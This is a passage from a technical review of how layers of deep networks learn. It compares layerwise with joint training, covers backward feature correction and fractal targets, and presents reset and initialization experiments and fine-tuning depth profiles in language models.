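A kernel method works in all 10,000 dimensions. The first layer of a network can find W*, which has 100 × 10,000 entries, from about a million examples, and this reduces the problem to 100 dimensions. A two-layer network then has to fit the remaining function with its outer layer, and fitting a polynomial of degree q in 100 dimensions takes about 100^q examples. A three-layer network only has to learn h, the cubic polynomial inside the tanh, which takes about 100³ examples, again a million. Its middle layer computes h, and its outer layer fits a function of one variable.

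The three-layer theorem establishes this for training in stages, assuming for simplicity that all the aⱼ are equal. Unlike Nichani and colleagues, who keep the first layer random, Dandi and colleagues first train W₁ over several steps, each on a fresh batch. They then reset W₂, take one large step on it, and fit the outer layer by regularized least squares.

Dandi and colleagues modify gradient descent for the step on W₂. They multiply the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, so that features with small variance count as much as the others. Without this correction, the step needs p^(2k) examples instead of p^k, or 10¹² instead of a million in the example. Much of the claimed advantage therefore depends on the correction.

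The theorem also requires g to have a linear part and P to have a quadratic part, so that the label correlates with the hidden features. The sign of a product of three features violates this requirement, much as the tree of products does.

For deeper targets, Dandi and colleagues expect the same reduction to continue. Suppose W* reduces the input to p₁ numbers, polynomials of degree k turn these into p₂ features, and one more polynomial of degree k′ produces h. They predict that the first stage takes dp₁ examples, the second p₁^k p₂ and the last p₂^k′. With d = 10,000, p₁ = 100, p₂ = 10 and cubic polynomials, these are 10⁶, 10⁷ and 1,000. For general depth, they prove only that one corrected gradient step on the next layer recovers h if the lower layers have already recovered the second-to-last set of features exactly. They don't prove that training reaches that point.

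### Backward feature correction

Layerwise training cannot repair a mistake in a frozen layer. In one small regression problem, the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the target is x₁ + 0.1x₂³. The lower layer can compute only linear functions, and the upper layer can add any multiple of x₂³ to its output. Trained alone, the lower layer learns x₁ + 0.3x₂, because 0.3x₂ is the best linear approximation to 0.1x₂³. If the lower layer is then frozen, the upper layer's best correction is to add 0.04x₂³, which reduces the mean squared error from 0.06 to 0.036. Training both layers together reduces it to zero, because as the upper layer learns the cubic term, the remaining error drives the lower layer to remove the 0.3x₂.

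Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, named this effect and proved that it allows gradient training to learn certain deep targets. Their networks use the activation σ(z) = z² and have connections that skip layers:

G_ℓ = σ( Σⱼ W_ℓⱼ Gⱼ ), for ℓ = 2, …, L

The sum runs over some of the earlier layers. G₀ is the input, and G₁ contains the squares of the input's entries, with the mean of each square subtracted. The output is the sum of the entries of G₂, G₃ and so on, with those of layer ℓ multiplied by a number α_ℓ. Since each layer squares its input, layer ℓ computes polynomials of degree 2^ℓ. The target is a network of the same form, and it must satisfy what Allen-Zhu and Li call an information gap, meaning α₂ = 1 and each later α_ℓ is much smaller than the one before.

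One of their examples is

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The lower layer should learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the next layer should use that result to compute the last term. But trained on its own, the lower layer fits the best degree-4 polynomial to the whole target. That polynomial generally contains x₃ too, so the next layer would build on a feature with unwanted x₃ terms.

By the theorem, a variant of stochastic gradient descent learns every target in the class to any accuracy, using a number of examples and steps polynomial in the input dimension d and the inverse error. Kernel methods need about d raised to a power proportional to 2^L. The proof also shows that once the first ℓ layers fit the target about as well as they can, the squared error in the features of a lower layer j is at most of order (α_(ℓ+1)/α_j)². If α₂, α₃ and α₄ are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, training layer 2 alone leaves a squared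 error of about 0.01 in its features, and training layer 3 along with it reduces that to about 0.0001.

The theorem allows the depth L to grow without bound as the dimension d grows, but only more slowly than log log d, which is about 2.6 when d is a million. It also applies to an algorithm that differs from ordinary training. The algorithm trains two linked copies of each layer's weights, uses penalties to keep them consistent, and initializes one copy with a matrix decomposition. It adds the layers in stages but, unlike layerwise training, keeps training the earlier layers after adding a new one.

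### Layerwise and joint training in experiments

On real images, freezing layers early does considerable harm. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and reached an accuracy of 67.3%. They then froze some of those layers and trained the rest of the network:

| Frozen layers | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
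| First nine | 69.8 |
| First seven | 72.3 |
| First five | 76.2 |
| First three | 78.6 |
| First one | 79.9 |
| None | 79.3 |

Freezing all nine layers lowered accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, even though they had been trained together. Full layerwise training did even worse. In moderately wide networks, its test accuracy stopped improving after about the third layer. Adding layers in stages while continuing to train the earlier ones gave almost the same accuracy as training everything from the start, so the drop in accuracy comes from freezing layers rather than from adding them in stages.

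The corrections are small. The average correlation between a neuron's weights before and after training with the higher layers was between 0.93 and 0.97. Allen-Zhu and Li see this as support for their theory, in which the lower layers are nearly right from the start because the higher levels contribute little to the target. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that a layer trained to feed the classifier directly may discard information that later layers would have used.

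Dandi and colleagues found no such penalty on their synthetic target. They trained three-layer networks with ordinary mini-batch gradient descent, either one layer at a time or all layers at once. Both methods began to learn at around d^1.5 examples and reached similar test errors. In both, the first layer's alignment with W* and the second layer's alignment with h rose at about the same number of examples.

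The structure of the targets probably explains the difference. In Dandi and colleagues' target, the label depends on the input only through W*x, so the first layer has no other directions to learn by mistake. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, x₃ enters only at the higher level, but the lower layer mistakenly learns it. Ren and colleagues' second condition, a clean signal, therefore holds for Dandi and colleagues' target but not for Allen-Zhu and Li's. This makes layerwise proofs a reasonable guide to joint training when the signal is clean, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that it isn't clean for natural images.

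Even with a clean signal, joint training may need less data than layerwise training. Daniely points out that perfecting a lower layer before training later ones wastes examples, since the later layers could start learning as soon as its features are good enough. A theorem about layerwise training can show that a certain number of examples is enough, but not how many ordinary joint training would use.

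According to Ren and colleagues, guarantees for networks with more than three layers are rare outside the kernel and mean-field regimes, and often require heavily modified algorithms or intermediate labels. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they still list combining their argument with backward feature correction as future work.

### Deep targets with no shallow approximation

A deep network may be able to represent a target that gradient descent cannot find. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, study this with fractals such as the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The network has to tell points in the remaining set from points in the gaps. A two-layer network needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of gaps, which is 1,023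 after ten rounds. A deep network can fold the two outer pieces onto each other in every layer, so it needs only a few neurons per layer.

Whether gradient descent finds the folds depends on where the examples lie. In what Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call a coarse distribution, most of the examples outside the set fall in the few large gaps. A small shallow network can already classify most points correctly, which gives training a starting point. In a fine distribution, most of the examples outside the set fall in the smallest gaps, so excluding the large gaps hardly improves accuracy.

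Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that gradient-based training is likely to fail on fine distributions. In experiments on a two-dimensional version of the Cantor set, networks trained with Adam reached almost zero error on coarse distributions, and deeper networks made better use of their parameters. Performance fell sharply on fine distributions. They conjecture that, in general, training a deep network succeeds only if a shallower one can approximate the target well.

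In the Random Hierarchy Model, the bottom layer predicts the label only slightly better than chance, yet the layers above can still learn the rest. This suggests that the bottom layer doesn't have to predict the label well. Gradient descent seems to need only a correlation with the label that is large enough to detect with the available examples. The tree of products and the finest fractals lack such a correlation.

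Deep targets can also be sensitive to noise. Li and Mossel (2025) prove this in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* for functions built by nesting nonlinear functions of separate, independent inputs. In the tree of majority votes, flipping each input with 1% probability changes the label 1.5% of the time with one level and 26% with ten. They use this sensitivity to derive lower bounds on the resources needed to learn such functions when the labels need not follow any of them exactly, including bounds on the number of examples neural networks need.

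These bounds are consistent with the positive theorems. The guarantees for the Random Hierarchy Model and for Daniely's label hierarchies assume labels that follow the hierarchy without error. Allen-Zhu and Li allow imperfect labels, but the information gap makes their targets close to polynomials of degree 4, which are much less sensitive to noise.

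## Which layers change in trained networks

Which layers change most in a trained network depends on how change is measured. A layer's gradient norm describes one moment of training. The distance moved is the norm of the difference between the layer's initial and current weights, and the relative change is that distance divided by the norm of the initial weights. The effect on the output is the change in f(x) when only that layer is updated.

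These measures can give conflicting results after a single step. The table shows one step of stochastic gradient descent in a three-layer network of width 1,000 under μP, written without multipliers and ignoring constants.

| | Middle layer | Outer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 32 |
| Distance moved | 1 | 0.03 |
| Relative change | 0.03 | 1 |
| Effect on the output | 1 | 1 |

Many experiments compare activations instead of weights. A layer's activations can change even if its own weights stay fixed.

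### Layers settle from the input upwards

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared each layer's activations during training with those of the finished network. For a set of images, the method keeps the directions that explain 99% of the variance in each set of activations. It then finds the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate most strongly and averages their correlations. In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers closer to the input reached their final state earlier, except at the very top, nearest the output.

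They used this in a method called Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one at a time, starting with the lowest. In a ten-layer network, the third layer stops updating after 30% of training. This roughly halves the computation in the backward pass if every layer needs the same amount, and in their experiments it also appeared to improve accuracy on new images. Allen-Zhu and Li found that freezing hurt, but they froze layers that had trained without the higher layers. Freeze Training first trains all the layers together, so the lower ones can adjust to the higher ones before they are frozen.

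The similarity measure may exaggerate how early the first layer settles, because it ignores linear transformations. If a first layer has at least as many neurons as inputs, its weighted sums can be linearly combined to produce any linear function of the input, for almost any weights. Without the 99% cutoff, the untrained layer's weighted sums would therefore score as perfectly similar to the trained layer's.

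Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that earlier layers tend to converge faster, and that they tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the target function while later layers learn the rapidly varying parts. They attribute the faster convergence to flatter minima for the earlier layers, which make the gradients more stable and better at predicting which way to move the weights. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two other explanations from the literature: later layers move further from their starting weights, and the gradients of early layers vanish as the loss falls.

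### How a layer with small gradients can settle first

Near its best value w*, a weight w has a loss of about ½k(w − w*)², where k is the curvature. The gradient is k(w − w*), so each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.45, an early weight has curvature 2, a later weight has curvature 4, and both start equally far from their best values. The early weight's gradient starts half as large, but its distance shrinks to a tenth at every step. The later weight overshoots each time, and its distance shrinks only to 80%. After ten steps, the later weight still has 11% of its original distance left, while the early weight has practically none.

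Flatness helps only up to a point. With curvature 0.1, a weight would still have 63% of its distance left after ten steps.

A layer may also settle early because its final state is close to its initial one. In the extreme case, a layer that barely trains looks settled from the start. The order in which layers converge is therefore not enough to tell whether a layer learned quickly or hardly learned at all.

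The order also results partly from how layers are stacked. The second layer's activations usually keep changing until the first layer's stop, even if W₂ has already stopped changing. The very top layers may be an exception because training pulls their activations towards fixed labels.

Normalization layers weaken the link between initial gradients and later learning speed. If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, doubling the matrix leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights, so every gradient step makes them longer. As the weights grow, their gradients shrink, and a step of a given size changes them by a smaller fraction. A layer that starts with a large gradient therefore slows its own learning. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) models this process and proves that, at any constant learning rate, the layers' effective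 learning rates converge to the same value even if the gradients explode at the start. Above a critical learning rate, the differences between layers widen before they shrink.

### Resetting one layer after training

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer measured how much a trained network depends on what each layer has learned. They reset one layer's weights to their initial values, left the other layers unchanged, and tested the network without retraining it. In a second test, they replaced the layer's weights with new random ones.

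In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer to its initial weights after training severely damaged performance, but resetting any later layer had little effect. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. This difference suggests that the later layers act mostly as random projections. The rest of the network has adapted to their particular initial weights, so it still works when the changes made by training are undone, but fails when the weights are replaced.

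How far a layer had moved did not predict the damage from resetting it. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarizes the finding for convolutional networks, where the later layers often moved a lot yet tolerated a reset to their initial weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that larger gradients in the lower layers would produce a gradual change from layer to layer, so they do not explain the sharp drop after the first layer well either.

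Later layers also tolerated resets better in wider networks, though this effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which is an easier task. VGG networks had more sensitive layers, but these were still near the input. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread out. These networks process the image in stages of successively lower resolution, and the first block of each stage was often sensitive.

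The table gives percentage test error rates for experiments on the other blocks. The second column averages over resets of a single block. In the last two columns, all these blocks either kept their random weights throughout training or were absent from the network.

| Network and data | Trained normally | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
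| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

A block that tolerates a reset may still be useful. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, ResNet-152 did much better with untrained blocks than with those blocks removed. Resetting all the tolerant layers of a ResNet-152 at once also worked badly on CIFAR-10, although resetting a better-chosen set of about half the layers did much less damage. The reset test therefore measures what one layer contributes when all the others are trained.

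### Initial scale in three-layer networks

How far each layer moves also depends on the scale of the initial weights. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) divides two-layer networks into three regimes by the relative change in the hidden neurons' incoming weights. As the width grows, this change tends to zero in the linear regime, stays of order one in the critical regime and grows without bound in the condensed regime. In the condensed regime, the neurons' weight vectors gather around a few directions, so a wide network behaves like one with only a few neurons.

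Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width*, extended this to the network

f(x) = (1/α) a · σ(W₂ σ(W₁x))

with ReLU activations and m neurons in each hidden layer. The entries of W₁, W₂ and a start with standard deviations β₁, β₂ and β₃. ReLU lets them move these scales out of the layers, which leaves two quantities that matter when β₂ and β₃ are proportional and all layers share one learning rate:

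β₃/β₁ ≈ m^(−γ₂) and β₁β₂β₃/α ≈ m^(−γ₃)

A larger γ₃ means a smaller initial output, and a larger γ₂ means the first layer starts with larger weights relative to the other two. Kernel scaling (γ₂ = 0, γ₃ = 1) and He initialization (γ₂ = ½, γ₃ = 1) both put the two hidden layers in the linear regime. Glorot and Bengio's compromise (γ₂ = 0, γ₃ = 3/2) puts the first layer in the critical regime.

A rough estimate for γ₂ = 0, when all weights start at a common scale β, shows why the first and middle layers behave differently. If the initial weights are small, the product of the norms of the three layers' learned parts must be about α to fit the data. Gradient flow increases all three squared norms by the same amount, so each learned part has a norm of about α^(1/3). The initial norm is about β√m for W₁ and about βm for W₂, which has m² entries. The learned part matches the initial norm at γ₃ =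 3/2 for the first layer but only at γ₃ = 3 for the middle layer. Between these values, the first layer condenses while the middle layer's relative change still tends to zero.

The experiments agree with this estimate where the two can be compared. On a problem with one input and four training points, the first layer's weights barely moved at γ₃ = 1 and condensed onto a few directions at γ₃ = 2. At γ₃ = 1.1, the relative change shrank with width m roughly as m^(−0.41) in the first layer and m^(−0.93) in the middle layer. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 therefore reduces the relative change about 7-fold in the first layer and 70-fold in the middle one.

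With larger initial weights in the first layer, the middle layer can instead change more than the first. At γ₂ = 0.7 and γ₃ = 2.5, the first layer was in the linear regime, with a relative change of about m^(−0.32), while the middle layer was close to critical. In a separate experiment at γ₂ = 0.5, the middle neurons' weight vectors were mostly unrelated at γ₃ = 2.2, but most pointed in nearly the same direction at γ₃ = 2.8.

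Zhou and colleagues found similar regimes on MNIST, but the boundaries between them are empirical and become sharp only at infinite width. They used full-batch gradient descent with squared loss. Setting a different learning rate for each layer, as in the usual mean-field rules, would move the boundaries.

### Which layer aligns best with the labels

We can also judge a layer by whether its updates move the outputs towards the right labels. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) measured this with each layer's term in the neural tangent kernel. For two classes with labels 1 and −1, the ideal term is positive for two examples of the same class and negative for two examples of different classes. A step on one example then moves the outputs for all other examples towards their own labels. The alignment score measures how similar the layer's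 term is to this ideal. Like a correlation, it doesn't depend on scale, so the size of the gradient doesn't affect it.

During training, the alignment score often rises most in a layer between the first and the last. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Lou, Mingard and colleagues, 2021) proposes the Equilibrium Hypothesis to explain this. In a deep random network, the forward overlap in a layer's term becomes nearly the same for all pairs of inputs after many layers, and so does the backward overlap after many layers in the other direction. The hypothesis is that alignment is highest in the layer where both overlaps have lost a similar amount of information about the inputs.

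For infinitely wide ReLU networks with He initialization, the differences that remain in the forward overlap at layer l are of order 1/l². In a network of L layers, those in the backward overlap are of order (l/L)³ when l is much smaller than L. Setting these equal gives

l ≈ L^(3/5)

Ignoring constants, the predicted best-aligned layer is the 8th in a 32-layer network and the 16th in a 100-layer network. Lou and colleagues trained fully connected networks of width 256 and various depths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The position of the best-aligned layer increased with depth at close to the predicted rate.

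The location of the balance point before training follows from the mathematics, but its link to alignment after training is a conjecture. The prediction also omits the constant, which depends on the training settings. In the fully connected networks, higher learning rates moved the peak towards the input. On CIFAR-10, the peak was in the middle layers of VGG-19 but very near the last layer of ResNet-18. Networks with higher peaks tended to be more accurate on new data, though the evidence for this is weak.

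### Language models

During pretraining, the size of a language model affects how early its layers settle. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) compared activations across checkpoints. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, nearly all layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training. In a model with 160 million parameters, most layers differed from their final state for most of training.

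Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a new objective, usually changes activations more in later layers than in earlier ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured this in 240 runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded the activations for 290 short inputs at seven depths before and after fine-tuning, rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining distance. In 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary training methods, a line fitted to the seven distances rose towards the output.

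The slope can be positive even when the last layer didn't change most. When Pythia-160m was trained on SimCSE, an objective that pulls two encodings of the same sentence together and pushes different sentences apart, the slope was 0.42, although the distance was 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 in the middle and 0.57 at the output. The last layer's share of the change also depends on the measure of similarity. In OPT-125m trained to predict the next token, the last layer accounts for practically all the change by one common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), but for only 56% of the summed distances.

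To test whether the slope comes from larger updates in later layers, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every AdamW step to 0.1% of the norm of that layer's weights. This makes the relative change per step equal across layers without changing the direction of any update. It doesn't equalize gradient norms, but AdamW already largely removes their effect on update size.

| Model | Objective | Usual slope | Slope with equal updates |
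|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked words | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| BERT-base | SimCSE | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 medium | Next token | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| OPT-125m | Next token | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| OPT-1.3B | Next token | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160m | Next token | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Next token | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The depth profile remains after the control in some models and disappears in others. Across five models with up to 350 million parameters, the slope stayed clearly positive in 12 of 20 combinations of model and objective. This included 10 of the 12 combinations for BERT, OPT and GPT-2, whose blocks apply attention and then the feed-forward network, but only two of the eight for Pythia and CodeGen, whose blocks apply both to the same input in parallel.

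This difference between block types reversed in the larger models, although Billa describes it as narrowing. For next-token training, OPT's slope exceeded Pythia's by 0.30 in the small models, but Pythia's exceeded OPT's by 0.17 in the models with more than a billion parameters. The reversal is based on one larger model of each type.

The control is also hard to interpret because it increased the total amount of change. In Pythia-160m, next-token training with equal updates gave distances of 0.37 near the input, 0.96 at 40% of the depth and 0.48 at the output. The slope was zero even though the middle changed much more than either end. In the SimCSE runs, distances above 1 were common at nearly every depth, which made it hard for a slope to appear. Billa argues that the slopes disappeared because SimCSE produces almost no gradient in the early layers of models that read from left to right,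 so the control enlarges updates that are mostly noise.

Accumulated changes could also explain a slope that remains after the control. Later activations inherit the changes made in earlier layers, so they may change more even if every layer's weights change by the same fraction. The control does not distinguish this effect from a greater need to adapt the later layers.

Billa also measured that need more directly, by training only the top layers for 2,000 steps and checking whether the loss came within 5% of full fine-tuning. For further training on the original objective, the top two of 24 layers were enough in Mamba-130m, but BERT-base needed the top six of 12. For SimCSE, both models needed every layer, even though most of the change in Mamba's activations was in the last one. Small changes in the early layers can therefore matter to the result. Layer-specific learning rates can help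 in pretraining too, where *One LR Doesn't Fit All* reports speedups of up to 1.5 times.
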